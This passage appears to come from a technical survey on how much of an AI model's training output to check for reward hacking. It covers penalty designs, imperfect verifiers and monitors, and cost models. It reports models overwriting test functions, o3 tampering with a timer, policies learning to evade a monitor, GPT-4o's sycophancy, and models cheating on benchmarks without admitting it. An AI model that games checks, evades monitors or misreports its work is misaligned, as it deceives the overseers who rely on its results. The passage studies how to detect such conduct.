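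The main experiments trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 40 steps, starting from a copy that already produced hacks in 24% of its outputs. The table gives the hack rate in the last ten steps. The shares refer to programs that passed the quick tests, or included their own tests and passed those.

| Share checked | How the system chose and used checks | Hacks among all outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | No checks | 53% |
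| 0.33 | Random groups, reflected penalty | 36–52% |
| 0.33 | Random single programs, reflected penalty | 46–56% |
| 0.33 | Fewest passes first, reflected penalty | Near zero |
| 0.2 | Fewest passes first, reflected penalty | 0.1–0.3% |
| 0.1 | Fewest passes first, reflected penalty | 40–45% |
| 0.1 | Fewest passes first, corrections 3.1 times as strong | 0.04% (one run) |

A random check rate of 0.33 is almost exactly the break-even rate for a 35% solve rate, so even the simple calculation predicts little deterrence. On held-out problems, hacks made up at most 0.3% of answers after targeted checking and 49% to 62% after random group checks. Targeted checking also affected more than successful hacks. Fewer than 0.4% of all training outputs, including correct ones, still defined their own test function, compared with 84% to 95% under random group checks.

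The penalty mattered as much as the choice of groups. In one comparison, the system checked the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step. When caught hacks received the ordinary failure reward, 46% of outputs were hacks at the end, no better than with random groups. With the reflected penalty, only 0.04% were hacks. Even checking every passing program wasn't always enough with the failure reward, and three runs ended with hack rates of 1%, 8% and 21%. Programs that solved the task properly but also defined their own tests still earned full reward, which reinforced the habit of defining tests.

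This result shows that an unbiased reward may not be enough to stop hacking. A doubly robust reward equals the true result on average, so on average a hack gets the same score as any other wrong program. That was enough in the arithmetic task. In LeetCode, full checking with the same target sometimes left hacking in place, so a sampled version that matched it on average might not do better.

Checks that go to groups with few passes can't also serve as the random sample for an alarm, because tasks where most programs pass may get no checks. In the LeetCode runs with the ordinary failure reward, the share of hacks that were in groups where at least 12 of the 16 programs passed rose from about half to over 80%.

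### The cost of noise

An unbiased correction can also adjust the pushes themselves. For each group, the system calculates the pushes that the proxy gives. With probability q, it then checks the whole group, calculates the pushes that true verdicts would have given, and adds the difference, divided by q, to the proxy's pushes. On average, this produces the same update as full checking. The method remains unbiased when GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, because the correction comes after the division. Li and colleagues take this method from a 2026 blog post by Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman, *Audit the group, not the patch*.

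The method did well in LeetCode. At a checking rate of 0.1, where fewest-first checking had failed, it reduced hacking to 0.8% in a single run. At a rate of 0.33, hacking ended below 2% in two of three runs and at 3.4% in the third.

In a second environment, Countdown-Code, a model with 3 billion parameters had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it could cheat by changing the target in its own solution file. Li and colleagues compared three ways of checking 28% of the passing answers: fewest passes first with the reflected penalty, inverse-probability weighting of single answers, and the group correction. All three reduced hacking to about 2% or less. But in each of three runs, the model trained with fewest-first checks was more accurate on new problems, by 6 to 12 percentage points over inverse-probability weighting and 8 to 12 points over the group correction.

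Full checking produces the update that the unbiased methods aim for, and it stayed within about two points of fewest-first checking in all three runs. The unbiased methods therefore did worse because of the randomness of their estimates and which groups they checked, not because of their target. At a checking rate of 0.28, the group correction multiplies each change by about 3.6 and applies it to a little over a quarter of the groups, so one step may strongly overcorrect and the next may reinforce hacks. Fewest-first checking is biased because it leaves the groups it skips uncorrected, but its updates are much steadier.

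Dividing by the spread causes further trouble when the correction enters the reward itself. In Countdown-Code, a pass earns 1.2, and a caught hack under inverse-probability weighting earns 1.2 + (−0.8 − 1.2)/0.28 = −5.94. Suppose a group has four hacks and four failures, and the checks catch one hack. After division, the caught hack gets a push of −2.42, but the other three each get +0.59. Averaged over all possible outcomes of the checks, the hacks in this group receive almost no net push, whereas full checking would give them a strong negative one. Hacking levelled off at 19% in a training run with this division and fell to 0.8% without it. A doubly robust reward of −19 would have the same problem in standard GRPO. Wang avoided it by using a training method that subtracts the average reward of the other answers but doesn't divide by the spread.

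The blog post and Li and colleagues disagree about which groups should get more checks. According to Li and colleagues, Sakib and co-authors favour groups with more passes, because this makes the estimate of the signal from full checking less variable. Li and colleagues favour groups with fewer passes, where an uncaught hack gains most. Sakib and co-authors worked with a fixed collection of attempts at software tasks and did not train a model on the results.

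The two recommendations answer different questions, but reducing variance doesn't always favour checking groups with many passes. Which groups it favours depends on how much a check would change the pushes in each group, and therefore on where the hacks are. In Countdown-Code, Li and colleagues chose checking probabilities to reduce the variance of the group correction, and these probabilities fell as the number of passes rose. In the one run they tried, accuracy on new problems was 6.8 points higher than with equal probabilities and 1.2 points lower than with fewest-first checking.

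### Why no single percentage follows

The checking rates in these experiments are not directly comparable. Wang's 5% is a share of all answers and excludes the checks used for the classifier. The quarter in the digit task and the 0.2 in LeetCode are shares of accepted outputs. In the Countdown-Code run with variance-reducing probabilities, a rate of 0.28 meant 1,498 checks among 10,240 outputs, or 15%. Choosing those probabilities took another 5,250 checks beforehand.

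Whether a checking rate is enough also depends on the strength of the correction. In LeetCode, checking a tenth of passing programs failed with one strength and succeeded with another. When the penalty was raised to −11.5 at the same rate, hacking was down to 2% around steps 16 to 20, and a developer who stopped the test at step 20 would have concluded that checking a tenth was enough. Hacking then climbed to 10% by the end of the 40 steps and to 45% within ten steps of a continuation.

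Whether checking works also depends on the state of the policy when checks begin. Fewest-first checking at a rate of 0.2 worked from the LeetCode checkpoint at step 80, but in a pilot by Li and colleagues that started from step 120, the same rule and rate left 31% of outputs as hacks.

None of the LeetCode or Countdown-Code comparisons started before hacking emerged. Starting earlier might require fewer checks, because there is less hacking to undo, but the checks would also rarely catch a hack. If one program in a thousand is a hack and the system checks 5% of 256 programs per step, it catches a hack about once in 78 steps. Until then, every hack receives its full reward. A doubly robust reward is still correct on average over many possible runs, but hacks can become common in far fewer than 78 steps, so in any one run they may spread before the first penalty.

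The models were also small, from half a billion to 4 billion parameters, and in each task one simple exploit accounted for most of the hacking. When every hack uses the same exploit, such as copying a hint or overwriting a test function, penalising one makes all the others less likely. A policy with many unrelated exploits would need a separate correction for each, and a more capable model might find a new exploit after training removes the first. The experiments don't measure how much either of these would raise the required checking rate.

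For some tasks, checking more final results barely helps. In another of Wang's experiments, a language model read a log of 16 sensor readings and answered yes or no. The right answer depended on up to three hidden events, and each event had one reading that indicated it imperfectly. When two or three events mattered, a yes-or-no verdict on the final answer gave almost no information about which readings to use. A model trained with a true verdict on every answer solved none of five versions of the task. A model trained with verdicts on 10% of the answers, and with the hidden events revealed for another randomly chosen 25%, solved eight of ten versions. At equal cost, models trained only with sampled verdicts on final answers solved two of ten versions with two events and none with three.

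A developer can instead estimate the necessary rate for a particular model and environment. Li and colleagues used the policy from the start of a run on about 1,000 prompts, obtained true verdicts, and calculated the total push that hacks would still receive under a given checking plan. If the total was negative, they predicted that the plan would suppress hacking. The prediction held in 33 of 39 runs, and in 13 of the 16 where they had committed to it beforehand. The size of the total was a less reliable guide than its sign. In the pilot from step 120, one rule made the total more negative than fewest-first checking did, but ended with more hacking (48% against 31%). The calculation describes only the starting policy, so a developer would need to repeat it as training changes where the hacks are.

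## When the check is wrong or looks for the wrong thing

The calculations so far treat every check as correct, but real checks can be wrong. A correct program can time out on a slow machine, and a full test suite can lack the one test that a hack would fail. Occasional timeouts mean that developers need more checks, but a gap in the suite can hide a hack however many programs they check.

### Correcting for a check's mistakes

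The *sensitivity* of a check, s, is the share of hacks that it flags. Its *specificity* is the share of other outputs that it clears, and its *false-positive rate*, f, is 1 minus the specificity. If the hack rate is p, the check flags a share s of the hacks and a share f of everything else, so the observed rate is

r = sp + f(1 − p) = f + (s − f)p.

Solving for p gives the corrected hack rate:

p = (r − f)/(s − f).

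Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose a check has 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate. If it flags 80 of 1,000 programs, the observed rate is 8% and the corrected rate is (8 − 5)/0.85, or 3.5%. The standard error is 1.0 percentage point, compared with 0.6 for a perfect check. If it flags only 40 programs, the corrected rate is −1.2%, which could be due to chance or to a false-positive rate that is not 5%.

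Now suppose the hack rate rises from 1% to 3%. The share of flagged programs rises only from 5.85% to 7.55%. With a significance level of 5% and a power of 80%, showing this rise takes about 1,280 checks, compared with 236 for a perfect check. At 13 checks per training step, that is 99 steps instead of 19. Most of the extra cost comes from false positives:

| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Checks to show a rise from 1% to 3% |
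|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 236 |
| 90% | 0% | 263 |
| 90% | 1% | 461 |
| 100% | 5% | 1,050 |
| 90% | 5% | 1,281 |

False positives matter so much because hacks are rare. At a hack rate of 1%, 10,000 programs include 100 hacks, and the check flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900 programs, which is 495. About 85% of the 585 flagged programs are not hacks, so a developer who penalised every flagged program would mostly be penalising legitimate work.

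Raising the alarm at the first flag no longer works either. Even if the policy never hacks, 13 checks produce at least one flag in 49% of steps. A CUSUM can allow for these false flags, but each flag then adds only 0.26 to the running total instead of 1.10. With A = 1,000, the alarm takes about 2,860 checks to detect the rise to 3%, compared with 525 for perfect checks.

Checking flagged programs a second time recovers most of the loss. Suppose a program counts as a hack only if a second check, with the same error rates but independent errors, also flags it. The combined false-positive rate is then 0.25% and the sensitivity is 81%. Showing the rise takes about 355 first checks and 20 to 30 second checks.

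The correction works only if the developers know s and f. They could measure f by running the check on 500 programs they know to be correct, which would give a standard error of about 1 percentage point. This contributes an error of about 1.1 points to the corrected hack rate that checking more of the policy's outputs doesn't reduce. In the example with 80 flags, the corrected rate would be 5.7% if f were really 3%, and 1.2% if f were 7%.

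The check's sensitivity (s) and false-positive rate (f) can also change during training. If the hack rate triples from 1% to 3% while s falls from 90% to 33%, the check still flags about 5.85% of programs, so the alarm misses the increase. If the hack rate stays at 1% while f rises from 5% to 6.7%, the check flags about as many programs as it would if the hack rate had risen to 3%. Developers therefore need to remeasure s and f on recent outputs.

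### Errors that more checks do not average out

A random error does not depend on the output's content. A correct program that times out by chance will probably pass when the developers run it again. Taking a majority vote of three checks with independent errors raises sensitivity from 90% to 97% and lowers the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.7%. The share of random errors also stabilises over many outputs, so the correction can subtract it.

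A *systematic* error recurs whenever an output has a certain property. Suppose neither the quick tests nor the full suite includes a list with repeated values. A program that removes duplicates before it finds the median then passes both every time. Ignoring false positives, the chance of catching a hack in n checks is 1 − (1 − sp)^n, where s is the check's sensitivity to that kind of hack. For this program s is zero, so the chance is zero however many checks are run.

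Adding a different check helps only if it catches what the first one misses. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in coding tasks, measures hidden tests, language-model judges and a detector of edited test files against human review. The judges were highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added very little. A flawed median program is more ambiguous, and a test with the right input could be more useful there than a judge's opinion.

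The type of error an evaluator makes matters a great deal in training. Wong and colleagues ran each condition with ten random seeds and found that simulated evaluators with purely random errors matched or beat realistic ones. With the simulated evaluator at 90% accuracy, a hack earned 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25, so hacking stayed below its break-even point. At 70% accuracy, the same calculation gives 1.4 for a hack and 0.65 for an honest attempt. Realistic evaluators that looked at least as accurate before training therefore did no better than a 70% evaluator that gave hacks the higher average reward.

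A policy trained against a monitor can learn to evade it. In the three runs that Wong and colleagues checked for evasion, the accuracy of the judge used as the monitor fell by 43%. Three other judges, not used in those runs, lost 30% to 34% of their accuracy on the same outputs. A vote among the four would have removed some errors, but all four shared many of them. More capable judges lost less accuracy, although all the judges had performed similarly before training.

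In another of their environments, a model wrote biographies and could invent facts. A probe there caught 68% of the hacks in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged as hacking increased sharply. Suppose such a probe has a 5% false-positive rate and the true hack rate is 20%. At 30% sensitivity, it flags 10% of outputs. A developer who corrects for false positives but still assumes 68% sensitivity would calculate a hack rate of 7.9%.

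The best threshold depends on what the developers do with the flags. Wong and colleagues recommend a low threshold when flags affect training, because the monitor then catches more hacks, though it also produces more false positives. When developers use the flags to estimate how often rare hacks occur, the extra false positives make the estimate much less accurate, as the table above shows.

Ten seeds per condition is more than most such experiments use, but each run is only one observation of whether hacking takes hold. On an easier set of problems, six out of ten unmonitored runs ended in hacking (95% confidence interval 26% to 88%), compared with all of them on the standard set. Even if none of ten runs hacked, the result would be compatible with a true rate of up to 26%.

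### Training against a faulty verifier

Researchers usually can't know how wrong a verifier is on each output. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where a program can calculate this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. A set of access rules allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the user's role. A language model explains each decision by citing features. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, so the program can work out exactly which features mattered to each decision. The true score rewards an explanation for citing those features and leaving out the rest.

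The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps against verifiers with deliberate faults. The exact verifier also scored every output, but it did not affect training in the faulty runs. The model's true score before training was 0.731. The table gives the faulty verifier's score at the end of training and the true score on 96 held-out cases, with two figures where there were two runs.

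| Verifier used for training | Its own score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.932, 0.887 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Does not penalise irrelevant features | 1.000, 0.988 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only the decision, not the reasons | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.814 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.515, 0.346 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Uses rules with one missing | 0.619, 0.458 | 0.875, 0.840 |
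| Language-model judge | 1.000 | 0.865 |

A verifier's own score did not reliably show what the model had learned. The verifier in the second row tests whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision, so citing irrelevant ones does not lower the score. The model learned to cite more features than it needed, in one case eight when only three mattered. On the held-out cases of the first run, this verifier gave an average score of 0.940, while the true score was 0.667. Its sampling rate during training was already 100%, so only a different check could have revealed the problem.

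With random errors, the true score ended below where it started. Misreading 15% of features affects about 80% of explanations, because each explanation involves ten features. The verifier's own score fell even further than the true score, so the developers would at least have known that something was wrong. The verifier with a missing rule also gave low scores, but it still ranked most explanations correctly, and the model trained against it did about as well as one trained on the exact score.

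Arunkumar and colleagues found the dangerous faults by testing the verifiers before training. They wrote explanations of known quality for 60 cases and counted how often each verifier preferred the worse of two. The verifier that ignored irrelevant features preferred the worse explanation 21% of the time. The one that checked only the decision did so 50% of the time, no better than chance, but it soon gave every output full marks, so the training algorithm had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps. At the same rate of wrong preferences, verifiers that overrated explanations did an estimated 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them (interval 1.7 to 7.3).

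The direction of these results replicated more reliably than their size. With the verifier that ignored irrelevant features, the model scored 0.218 points lower than with exact training in the original experiment, but only 0.017 to 0.096 points lower in ten runs with other software and settings. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, but none accounted for it.

A second check that seems sound can miss the same damage. When the researchers tested their models on real access policies, the model that cited too many features had the highest overall score, 0.779. Its explanations included nearly every relevant feature, which on these policies outweighed the penalty for citing irrelevant ones. Only a separate measure, the share of cited features that were relevant, showed the damage.

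### The GPT-4o update

Developers of released models often don't have a list of faults to look for, let alone an exact verifier. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) how the update passed its checks.

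Before releasing the update, OpenAI had run automatic evaluations of skills and behaviour, asked experts to try the model, and compared the new and old versions with a small group of users. The evaluations generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the update. None of the evaluations used to decide on release measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update.

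The rollout ended on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear, and OpenAI began restoring the old version on Monday. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week, so the update had already reached a very large audience.

Testing the update on more users would probably not have helped. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The user test relied partly on the same ratings, so it shared the proxy's systematic error. A larger test would have measured more precisely how much people liked the new version, which could have made releasing it look safer.

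Reading a small sample for sycophancy would have been more useful. OpenAI gave no figures for how common sycophantic answers were, but if they had risen from 2% to 10%, accurate reviewers would have needed only about 37 answers to detect the increase. The testers were also right to be uneasy, but nobody had turned their unease into something reviewers could count. OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its release evaluations and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when the evidence is qualitative.

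### Goblins in the metaphors

A year later, OpenAI described a much less serious fault that took longer to trace. Its models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors (*Where the goblins came from*, 2026). The habit didn't show up as a drop in an evaluation or a jump in a training metric.

After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI then began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked the team to include the word in its search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not look alarming at the time. The team found the source only after users and staff saw another increase with GPT-5.4.

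The source was a reward for training an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined, this reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent in them as in other responses. The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it showed the same habit.

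The difficulty was knowing which word to count. Sample size was not an obstacle, because a program can count a word in every response with very little computation. A program could also compare the frequency of every word between two versions of a model, but with so much text, thousands of words would show measurable changes, most of them harmless. Someone would still have to decide which changes were faults. Even among words for creatures, OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

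Sampling equally from each personality would have helped find the cause by showing the difference quickly, whereas a random sample of 1,000 responses contains only about 25 Nerdy ones. But equal sampling only helps once someone has thought to look for creatures.

### Hacking by o3

With coding agents, by contrast, evaluators know roughly what to look for, but the hacks can be concentrated in a few tasks. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 15 days testing early versions of OpenAI's o3. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports that METR detected attempts at reward hacking in roughly 1% of all task attempts. In one task, speeding up a calculation on a graphics chip, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts. One method made the timer record an implausibly short time.

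These attempts would have counted as excellent results under automatic scoring alone. METR, an outside evaluator, noticed the tampering and gave successful hacks a score of zero. METR may still have missed some hacks, because OpenAI warned that detecting them reliably would probably require analysing the model's internal reasoning.

A larger sample would have helped here only if the extra attempts were on the right tasks. At an overall rate of 1%, 24 attempts drawn at random from all tasks have a 21% chance of including a hack. At the chip task's rate of 5 in 24, the same number of attempts at that task has a chance of over 99%. The rate for that task is still uncertain after 24 attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 42%. More attempts at it would narrow this interval but provide no information about tasks that METR did not include.

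### Reading transcripts for cheating

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reviewed its own records to find out how often models had cheated on its evaluations. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI reported successful cheating on all three benchmarks they discussed. They define cheating as solving a task in a way that undermines what the evaluation is meant to measure.

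| Benchmark | How models cheated | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, security puzzles | Finding answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | Looking up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passing the tests without a real repair | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, security flaws | Crashing the server instead of using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

The original automatic graders had marked all of these attempts as successes. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains that there were too many transcripts for people to read, so three language models scored each one against a list of known kinds of cheating, with an "other" category for anything unexpected. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5 out of 10, and people confirmed every case of successful cheating.

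Human confirmation matters when cheating is this rare. If a reviewing tool had 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, and 0.3% of transcripts contained cheating, about 95% of its flags would be wrong. But confirming flags doesn't find cheating that the tool missed, so CAISI gives its percentages as lower bounds.

Reading every transcript with a cheap judge was clearly a better way to find cases than having people read a modest random sample. The 2,490 software-repair transcripts covered five models on 498 tasks. CAISI found five in which the model passed the tests without a real repair, all from OpenAI's o4-mini. A random sample of 100 transcripts would have had a 19% chance of including at least one of the five, compared with 68% for a sample of 100 from o4-mini alone.

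A random sample of unflagged transcripts would instead have estimated how many cases the judge missed. If people had read 300 of them and found no missed cases, the 95% upper bound would still have been roughly two dozen, more than three times as many as CAISI found in the software-repair transcripts. A useful bound would require a much larger sample, but without any random sample of unflagged transcripts, there is no statistical bound on the number of missed cases.

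More runs of the security tasks would have added less information than the same number of independent samples. CVE-Bench had only 15 tasks, and CAISI found that several models exploited the same loopholes in a few of them, so the design effect was probably large. Closing those loopholes would help more than measuring more precisely how often models exploit them.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a similar method in 2026 for *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, in which a language model reviewed complete records of security tasks. AISI first tested this monitor on cases of cheating that people had found by hand, to estimate how many it would miss. All five models attempted to cheat, each in between 7.8% and 14.1% of its 475 runs, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. AISI calls these figures lower bounds. They include unsuccessful attempts, so they are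 not comparable with CAISI's percentages. Asking the models could not replace the monitor, because they did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as cheating. METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR's estimate of how long a task the model could complete depended heavily on how it detected and treated the cheating attempts. More runs would reduce the sampling error in the estimate but wouldn't remove this dependence.

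Evaluators can avoid some of these difficulties by using tasks that can't be solved honestly, so that every pass is a hack and the ordinary test suite identifies it without false positives. According to CAISI's *Background*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and the AI company Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, and some leading models cheated in a majority of cases. That cheating rate applies to impossible tasks, though, and a model may cheat less often when it can solve the task honestly.

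## Choosing a rate: the cost of checking against the harm before an alarm

Checking more outputs brings the alarm sooner, but every check uses compute or a reviewer's time. The best sampling rate minimises the cost of checking plus the harm done before an alarm. Developers can calculate it from four quantities: the cost of a check, c; the chance that drift begins at any given output, λ; the extra harm per output after drift begins, ℓ; and the number of checks needed to raise an alarm after drift begins, K.

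### The square-root rule

If the system checks a random share b of outputs, the checks cost cb per output. Each drift lasts about K/b outputs before the alarm and does ℓK/b of extra harm. Since drift begins at a share λ of outputs, the average cost per output is

cb + λℓK/b.

The slope of this cost, c − λℓK/b², is zero at

b* = √(λℓK/c).

At this rate the two terms are equal and add up to 2√(cλℓK). The formula assumes that drift is rare, that the harm stops at the alarm, and that checking doesn't change the chance of drift.

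Take the price of a check as the unit of cost, so that c = 1. Suppose the hack rate jumps from 2% to 5%, which takes 424 checks to detect, and each extra hack does as much harm as ten checks cost. Then ℓ is 0.03 × 10 = 0.3. Let λ be one in a million, which means that drift begins in about one in ten runs of 400 steps with 256 outputs each. The best rate is

b* = √(0.000001 × 0.3 × 424) ≈ 1.1%.

The delay is about 37,600 outputs, or 147 steps, and the policy produces about 1,130 extra hacks in that time. For every million outputs, the developers spend about 11,300 on checks and can expect the same amount of harm from drift.

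The best checking rate grows with the square root of the harm each hack does. If each hack did four times the damage, the best rate would only double, to 2.3%. The delay before an alarm would halve, so each drift would do twice as much harm in total as before.

This reasoning applies when each hack becomes more harmful. If hacks become more frequent instead, K falls as ℓ rises. For a jump from 2% to 20%, ℓ is 1.8 but K is only 23, and the best rate drops to 0.64%. For a rise from 2% to 3%, ℓ is 0.1 and K is 3,118, so the best rate is 1.8%. Small drifts justify more checking than large ones because they last much longer before an alarm.

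The minimum cost depends on the price of a check only through the product cK. Halving the price of a check therefore saves nothing if it then takes twice as many checks to raise the alarm, which can easily happen when cheaper checks make mistakes. Wang compares ways of gathering evidence in a similar way, by dividing the price of an episode and its check by the information they provide.

A rate chosen this way is for detection only. In the LeetCode environment, developers had to catch about a third of hacks to remove the incentive to hack on a typical task, so a 1.1% rate would have deterred almost no hacking.

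### Savings from adaptive checking

Cao's bound implies a delay of at least about K + 1/b outputs for a rule that checks everything once there are grounds to suspect drift. At that delay, the cost per output is cb + λℓ(K + 1/b), which is lowest at b = √(λℓ/c). K no longer affects the best rate, because the system checks every output while it gathers the evidence, whatever its routine rate.

In the example, the best routine rate falls to about 0.055%, or one check every seven steps. The delay is 424 + 1,826 = 2,250 outputs, with about 68 extra hacks. For every million outputs, there are about 550 routine checks, and drift does harm equivalent to about 675 checks. The burst after onset adds another 424 checks. The total is equivalent to about 1,650 checks, compared with 22,600 for random checking.

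No known rule achieves this delay. In the running example, DE-CuSum took about 35 steps at a 1% rate, which corresponds to a delay of roughly K + 85/b. With that delay, the best rate is about 0.5% and the alarm takes about 17,000 outputs. The total cost is about 10,700 per million outputs, which is still less than half the cost of random checks.

### When the estimates are wrong

Developers seldom know λ or ℓ to within a factor of ten. The table shows what happens if they check outputs at random at a rate of 1.13% and their estimate of either λ or ℓ is wrong. Costs are per million outputs, and K stays at 424.

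| True value of λ or ℓ | Best rate | Cost at the best rate | Cost at 1.13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the estimate | 0.36% | 7,100 | 12,400 |
| As estimated | 1.13% | 22,600 | 22,600 |
| Ten times the estimate | 3.57% | 71,300 | 124,100 |

A tenfold error in the estimate of either λ or ℓ, whether too high or too low, raises the cost 74% above the minimum. If both estimates are ten times too low, the cost is five times the minimum.

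Underestimating the danger adds about 52,800 per million outputs, compared with about 5,300 for overestimating it. Developers who are unsure of λ should therefore use the average of its plausible values rather than the middle one. If one in ten million, one in a million and one in 100,000 are equally likely, the average is 3.7 in a million and the best checking rate is 2.2%.

The choice of rate also depends on the length of the run. Over one 400-step run with no checks, drift would do about 1,500 of harm on average. With checking at 1.13%, the checks and the remaining harm would total about 2,100, so it would be better not to check. If drift were ten times as likely, the harm without checks would be about 11,500, and checking at 3.57% would reduce the total to about 7,000. The calculation should also cover any period in which people use the finished model, since undetected drift continues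 to do harm after training.

### Duncan's control charts

Manufacturers have a long history with this calculation. On a control chart, an inspector measures a sample of items every h hours, plots the average and looks for a fault if it falls outside set limits. In 1956 Acheson Duncan showed how to choose the sample size, the interval and the limits to give approximately the highest average net income. Singh and Khanday (2016), in *Economic Design of X̄ Control Chart Under Measurement Error*, restate his cost function and derive an approximate best interval:

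h = √[(S + αT) / (ηM(1/P − 1/2))].

Here S is the cost of a sample, α the chance that a sample gives a false alarm, and T the cost of a false alarm. Faults begin η times per hour, each costs M per hour while it lasts, and a sample reveals an existing fault with probability P. Detection takes 1/P samples on average. The half appears because a fault begins, on average, midway between two samples.

Suppose a machine develops a fault once every 100 hours and then loses 100 an hour. If S + αT is 1 and P is 90%, the inspector should take a sample every 1.28 hours. If the loss rises to 400 an hour, the interval halves to 0.64 hours, in line with the square-root rule.

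Duncan's formula includes the cost of false alarms in the cost of a sample, and the same adjustment works for AI outputs. If a false alarm costs F and occurs once every A checks, the effective cost of a check is c + F/A. With F = 500 and A = 1,000, this cost rises from 1 to 1.5 and the best rate falls to 0.92%. Raising A to 5,000 increases K to about 520 but lowers the total cost by about 5%.

His full cost function also divides by a term that allows for the time the process spends out of control, when a new drift can't begin. The simple model omits this term. The correction is tiny at λ = one in a million, but at one in 100,000 it lowers the cost of checking at 1.13% from about 124,000 to 93,000 per million outputs.

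Goel, Jain and Wu (1968) found the exact optimum for Duncan's model in *An Algorithm for the Determination of the Economic Design of X-Charts*. H. M. Taylor extended economic design to the CUSUM the same year, according to *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart* (Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay, 2024). That paper's own method minimises cost and detection delay together, giving a range of designs in which neither can be reduced without increasing the other.

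In 1986 Lorenzen and Vance published a cost formula that they believed would work for every control chart. Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi (2017), in *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts*, showed that it fails for charts that carry evidence forward from earlier samples, as a CUSUM does. In their simulations of another such chart, the cost calculated by the formula was wrong by up to 20%. The simple model for AI outputs makes a similar approximation by treating K as fixed, whatever the running total is when drift begins.

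Few factories use these designs. Celano (2011), in *On the constrained economic design of control charts*, blames simplifying assumptions that ignore the practical limits of a production line, such as the time workers have for inspection. The size of the next shift in the process is also hard to predict, so some later designs average the cost over a range of sizes. Others limit how often false alarms may occur, regardless of the cost calculation. *Robust Economic Control Chart Design* uses several cost scenarios instead of one set of estimates.

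Using data from a Portuguese pulp and paper plant, *Control charts* (2004) found that a cost-based design could reduce costs substantially compared with conventional procedures. An approximate optimum is often good enough. In one example from *An approximate optimal economic inspection interval* (Deeb and Hryniewicz, 2004), a simple formula gave an interval 16% shorter than the best one, but the financial result was only 1% worse. When inspection was expensive, with each one costing half the net benefit of correcting a fault, the result was 14% worse. *The Bayesian process control with multiple assignable causes* (2012) shows that with costly inspections, it may even be best not to start the process at all.

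### Drift that continues after the alarm

If the system produces another R outputs between the alarm and the repair of the policy, each drift causes a further ℓR of harm. This adds λℓR to the cost per output but doesn't change the best sampling rate, because R doesn't depend on b. For the same reason, the approximate formula for Duncan's interval doesn't include the time needed to find a fault.

The extra harm during a repair can be much larger than everything else in the calculation. *Low vs High Stakes Alignment*, a set of research notes, suggests one to three months as the time between collecting data and deploying a model trained on it. A service that produces a million outputs a day would deliver about 900,000 extra bad outputs during a 30-day repair, compared with 1,130 before the alarm. Faster repair would then prevent much more harm than a higher sampling rate. Developers can often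 restore an earlier version in the meantime, as OpenAI did within days with GPT-4o, but this doesn't undo the harm already done to users.

A long delay can also make the repair harder. In the LeetCode experiments, targeted checks worked less well when they began later. If each output of delay adds one output to the repair time, the harm that depends on the delay doubles, and the best rate rises by a factor of √2, from 1.13% to 1.6%.

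Growing drift is another reason to check early. If the hack rate rises by half a percentage point per step, increasing the sampling rate from 1% to 5% only about halves the delay before the alarm, but it cuts the extra hacks in that time from almost 600 to about 170. The reduction in hacks is larger because the steps avoided are the ones with the highest hack rates.

### Low stakes and high stakes

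In the cost model, harm builds up gradually and developers can stop it. Christiano's *Low Stakes Alignment* (2021) describes when this assumption is reasonable. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect data and retrain. AI systems must also be unable to corrupt the training process or seize control before retraining changes their behaviour.

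In his formal version, a system makes T decisions. Let ρ be the most utility that a single decision can lose if the system behaves well afterwards, and let k be the number of decisions between collecting data and using a model trained on it. The goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what a well-aligned model would achieve. The average shortfall per decision is then at most about ρk/√T, ignoring a constant factor. With k = 1,000, this limit is too loose to be useful until T is well above a million, but at 100 million decisions it is about a tenth of ρ.

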